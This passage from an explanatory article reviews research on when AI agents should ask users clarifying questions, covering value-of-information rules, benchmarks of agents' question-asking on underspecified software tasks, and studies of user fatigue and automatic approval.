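where p is the chance that the default is wrong for this user, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of the interruption. The rule assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent follows it.

Suppose the agent is about to connect the application to an outside login company. There is a 10 percent chance that customer data has to stay on the developer's own servers, and moving the logins later would take 20 hours, so the expected loss from not asking is 2 hours. If reading the question, answering it and getting back to other work takes 3 minutes, the agent should ask. It should ask even if the chance of a problem is only 1 percent, because the expected loss would be 12 minutes.

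Now suppose the agent has set logins to expire after 24 hours. There is a 40 percent chance that the developer wants a different length, but changing it takes 2 minutes. The expected loss is 48 seconds, so a 3-minute question is not worth asking. The agent could instead mention the 24 hours in its final message, which takes seconds to read. This would be different for a bank, where a login that lasts too long could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

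Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version of this rule. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b represents the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, b_y represents those beliefs after an answer y, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given b. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the burden of asking it. If the answer always leads to the right choice, as in the login examples, the formula reduces to p · L.

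A simpler policy is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level. With a threshold of 80 percent, the agent would ask about the login length but not the customer data, when it should do the opposite. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on tasks that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

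Estimating p is hard. If an agent uses an outside login company in 95 percent of runs, that doesn't mean 95 percent of developers want one. If post-training has made the agent choose its default more often, an agent that judges its confidence by how consistently it makes the same choice will ask too rarely. Dong and colleagues instead have the model state the probability of each thing the user might want. This may work better, since GPT-4o could describe a distribution that it failed to sample from.

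### How often agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents notice missing details. (An earlier version was called *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*.) The study used 500 reports of software problems from GitHub that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary, keeping specific terms but dropping much of the detail, such as code and error messages. Reports that were incomplete when written usually contain more of this detail, so the missing information should have been unusually easy to notice.

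The models almost never asked questions when they had no instructions about asking. The researchers then gave each model either the full report or the summary, with prompts that allowed questions. The neutral prompt said the model could ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked about summaries, neutral / strong prompt | Asked about full reports, neutral / strong prompt |
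|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 82% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 90% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 34% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 6% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 94% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 asked about most of the summaries and few of the full reports under both prompts. Llama asked about summaries and full reports at nearly the same rate, so its questions are weak evidence that anything was missing.

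These models date from 2024 and 2025, but some newer agents also seldom ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents, including one built on GPT-5.4, that search the web and write long reports. The researchers collected 176 pairs of questions, each made up of a person's original question and a version with information added after the person saw an agent's first answer. The original most often lacked the scope, such as a period or country (45 percent), or a precise technical term (37 percent). The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking.

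In Amplifying's study, Claude Code asked a clarifying question in 136 unclassified answers, about 6 percent of the 2,430 runs. The true share is probably higher, because this count omits questions in answers that also named a tool. Ong and Vikati report that Claude Code was most often cautious when asked for feature flags or background jobs. In one example, it asked how many jobs the developer expected and whether the jobs had to survive a restart.

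The choices Claude Code asked about most often may not have been the ones where a mistake is hardest to fix. Forty-one percent of the answers about feature flags went unclassified, compared with 7 percent of those about databases, which are usually much harder to replace. These figures are only a rough guide to how often it asked, because answers also went unclassified for other reasons.

Training can make agents ask more. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions about 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Choosing the right questions is harder. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT writes several programs for the same request and asks about differences in what they do. Such a method can miss strong defaults. If every sample program uses passwords,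 for example, the method finds no difference and doesn't ask the developer about login methods.

### How much the answers recover

In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. A simulated user answered from the full report and could also say which files needed changing. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full reports, Sonnet 3.5 up to 80 percent and Llama 54 percent. These figures don't measure how much of the loss asking recovered, because a model that solves 40 problems with full reports and 30 with summaries would already score 75 percent without asking anything.

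Two newer studies give enough detail to calculate the recovered share. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used 250 incomplete versions of similar reports, with one model writing the questions and another fixing the software. The researchers also trained a small model, Clariti, to ask for information that helps with the task and that a user could plausibly supply.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger projects, using 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to write the software without further help. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test.

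| Test | Success without questions | With questions | With full details | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes, GPT-5 asking | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
| Software fixes, Clariti asking | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |
| Upwork projects, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| Upwork projects, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

The models' guesses were evidently poor substitutes for the missing details, and asking questions recovered more than half of what was lost. Of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested by letting them ask questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 67 percent of the projects.

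The rise from 6 to 49 percent partly reflects the strict scoring. The projects have about five tested requirements each. An agent that independently met each one 57 percent of the time would meet all five in about 6 percent of projects, and at 87 percent it would meet all five in about half. Some failures may have been minor. The tests start each program in a fixed way and require particular inputs and outputs, which agents partly had to learn from the client. An agent that guessed the wrong format could fail a test even if the client could have fixed the problem in minutes.

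Even with full details, agents failed to solve a quarter or more of the projects. The software was hard to write, and models also follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them. Agents didn't always understand the client's answers either. Depending on the model, they later gave a wrong account of 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

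The content of the questions matters more than their number. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano each asked about five questions per report, but GPT-5's questions led to a success rate of 35.6 percent and nano's to 29.6 percent. Clariti asked three questions and did about as well as GPT-5, with a lead of 1.2 points, or three problems out of 250.

The researchers conclude that asking questions users can't answer harms the result. When they removed the reward for answerable questions from Clariti's training, success fell from 36.8 to 24.4 percent. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent, and an early version of Clariti had a success rate of only 24.2 percent even though 38 percent of its questions were answerable. Something other than answerability must explain most of the difference in success.

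Questions asked at the start also can't uncover preferences that people form later. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, 31 percent of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation, and some clients may have thought of them only after seeing a draft. A developer who has never heard of emailed login links needs them explained before a question about login methods is much use.

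### Business users and an AI's analysis

Simulated users read everything and always know what they want. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested real people. Ten marketing and sales professionals looked for shortcomings in eight AI analyses of a television company's sales, using a plain-language account of what the AI had done. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants were paid $8, and the three best performers got a $6 bonus.

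One request was to maximize sales by adjusting the factors that drive them, such as advertising spending, "within reasonable ranges." The AI kept each factor within its historical range, so it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. None of the ten participants mentioned this restriction, although spotting it takes no technical knowledge.

The result is good evidence that people can leave an important choice unmentioned even when they have a reason to look for problems, but weaker evidence that nobody noticed it. Virk and Liu asked for shortcomings, so a participant who saw the restriction and thought it sensible might not have mentioned it. The dataset covers only 27 weeks, so a forecast for spending far outside the historical range would be unreliable. A better analysis would have mentioned the restriction and let the company decide whether to test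 a larger budget.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 new participants to test two changes to the presentation. All 18 saw the AI's decisions as separate steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives, such as a different measure of forecasting error. Nine people saw each version of each task.

The clearest gain came from a task about the best price between $800 and $1,200, for which the AI had tested only one price:

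| Presentation | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Adding alternatives seems to have removed the benefit of the steps, but a difference as large as 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. The comparison with the first survey is weaker still, because the second survey used newly generated analyses. Virk and Liu report no significance test.

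The effect of showing alternatives varied by task. On four of the eight tasks, participants who saw them found the most flaws by a large margin, though most of these flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. On three others, participants who saw only the steps found more. The researchers suggest that technical alternatives can overwhelm people but may also prompt them to think harder. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical and focused on method.

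This suggests that a model should describe the alternatives to its defaults by their consequences. A marketing manager may not know whether to prefer mean squared error or mean absolute error, but can easily say whether the company would consider spending more on advertising than it ever has.

### Listing assumptions beside the answer

An agent can also state its assumptions and let the user correct them, which avoids an interruption. In three of the four conditions tested by Wen and colleagues, however, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the missing details. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may have stated them mainly when the question was especially unclear, and no user was there to correct a wrong one.

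The same tests show why a report needs such a statement. Removing details from the question made the reports less useful for answering the original version, but did not significantly change how often the cited sources supported the reports' claims. Checking the citations may therefore not reveal that a report covers the wrong period or country.

It is less certain whether people read lists of assumptions and act on them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a related display that shows the claims in an AI's answer to a scholarly question alongside the evidence for them. The display made participants more cautious about the model, but they may not have edited their text much. One explanation the researchers suggest is that learning the display took attention away from the writing. Most people who studied CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations noticed something new, but they did so as part of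 a study. Virk and Liu's participants had to read the steps because the survey asked them to restate the AI's method, whereas someone who only wants a chart can skip the list.

### Fatigue and automatic approval

Asking about every open detail would mean too many questions. Even the small login page leaves half a dozen details open, and a developer who gets that many questions may stop reading them and accept whatever the agent recommends.

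In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and burden of questions by testing eight models on customer service and shopping tasks. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. With no limit on questions, the models asked an average of 2.84 per session, which raised the task score by about 14 points over not asking.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in user-attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
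|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 80% |

The measure of burden counts each question and adds a penalty if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. Asking only one question kept about half the benefit, so later questions helped less on average but still added a substantial amount.

To check the measure, two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. When one conversation contained more questions, they judged it more tiring in only 62.5 percent of cases. When the number of questions was equal, they judged the one that scored higher on the measure more tiring in 75 percent. Nearly all of that agreement came from whether the questions were worth asking, and their length hardly mattered. The annotators read other people's conversations, so their judgments are evidence about which questions seem tiresome, but not about how people behave after a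 day of answering them.

Models differ greatly in how well they use a user's attention. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16 percent, and a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues did not reduce it at all. Zhang and colleagues describe the adapted rule as weighing how much a question would reveal about the user's needs. If it left out the loss from a wrong choice, the trial did not fully test the original rule.

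Users may also start approving choices without reading them carefully, which is a different problem from fatigue. Simulated users can't reveal it because they answer every question from their instructions. Automatic approval could make trivial questions more harmful than they look. In the example about customer data, the question prevents an expected loss of 2 hours when the developer reads it carefully. If the developer reads such questions carefully 90 percent of the time, it saves 108 minutes on average, but if a series of trivial questions lowers that rate to 30 percent, it saves only 36 minutes. A log would also record that the developer had approved the outside company, so a default the developer never noticed would look like a deliberate choice.

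The burden of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites work by Adamczyk and Bailey in which task results depended on when an interruption came. Asking about customer data before starting can save the agent a rewrite, but asking halfway through may interrupt a developer who has moved on to something else.

In the shopping tasks, missing information was a bigger problem than too many questions. Each request left out an average of 7.1 requirements, and the agents obtained only 31 percent of them even without a limit. Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13 percent, mostly by removing questions that were not worth asking. In the shopping tasks, however, it also blocked some useful questions, because agents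 mistook options listed on a product page for preferences the shopper had expressed. When the researchers required a specific reason for blocking each question, the task score rose by 5.2 points on the three models they tested.
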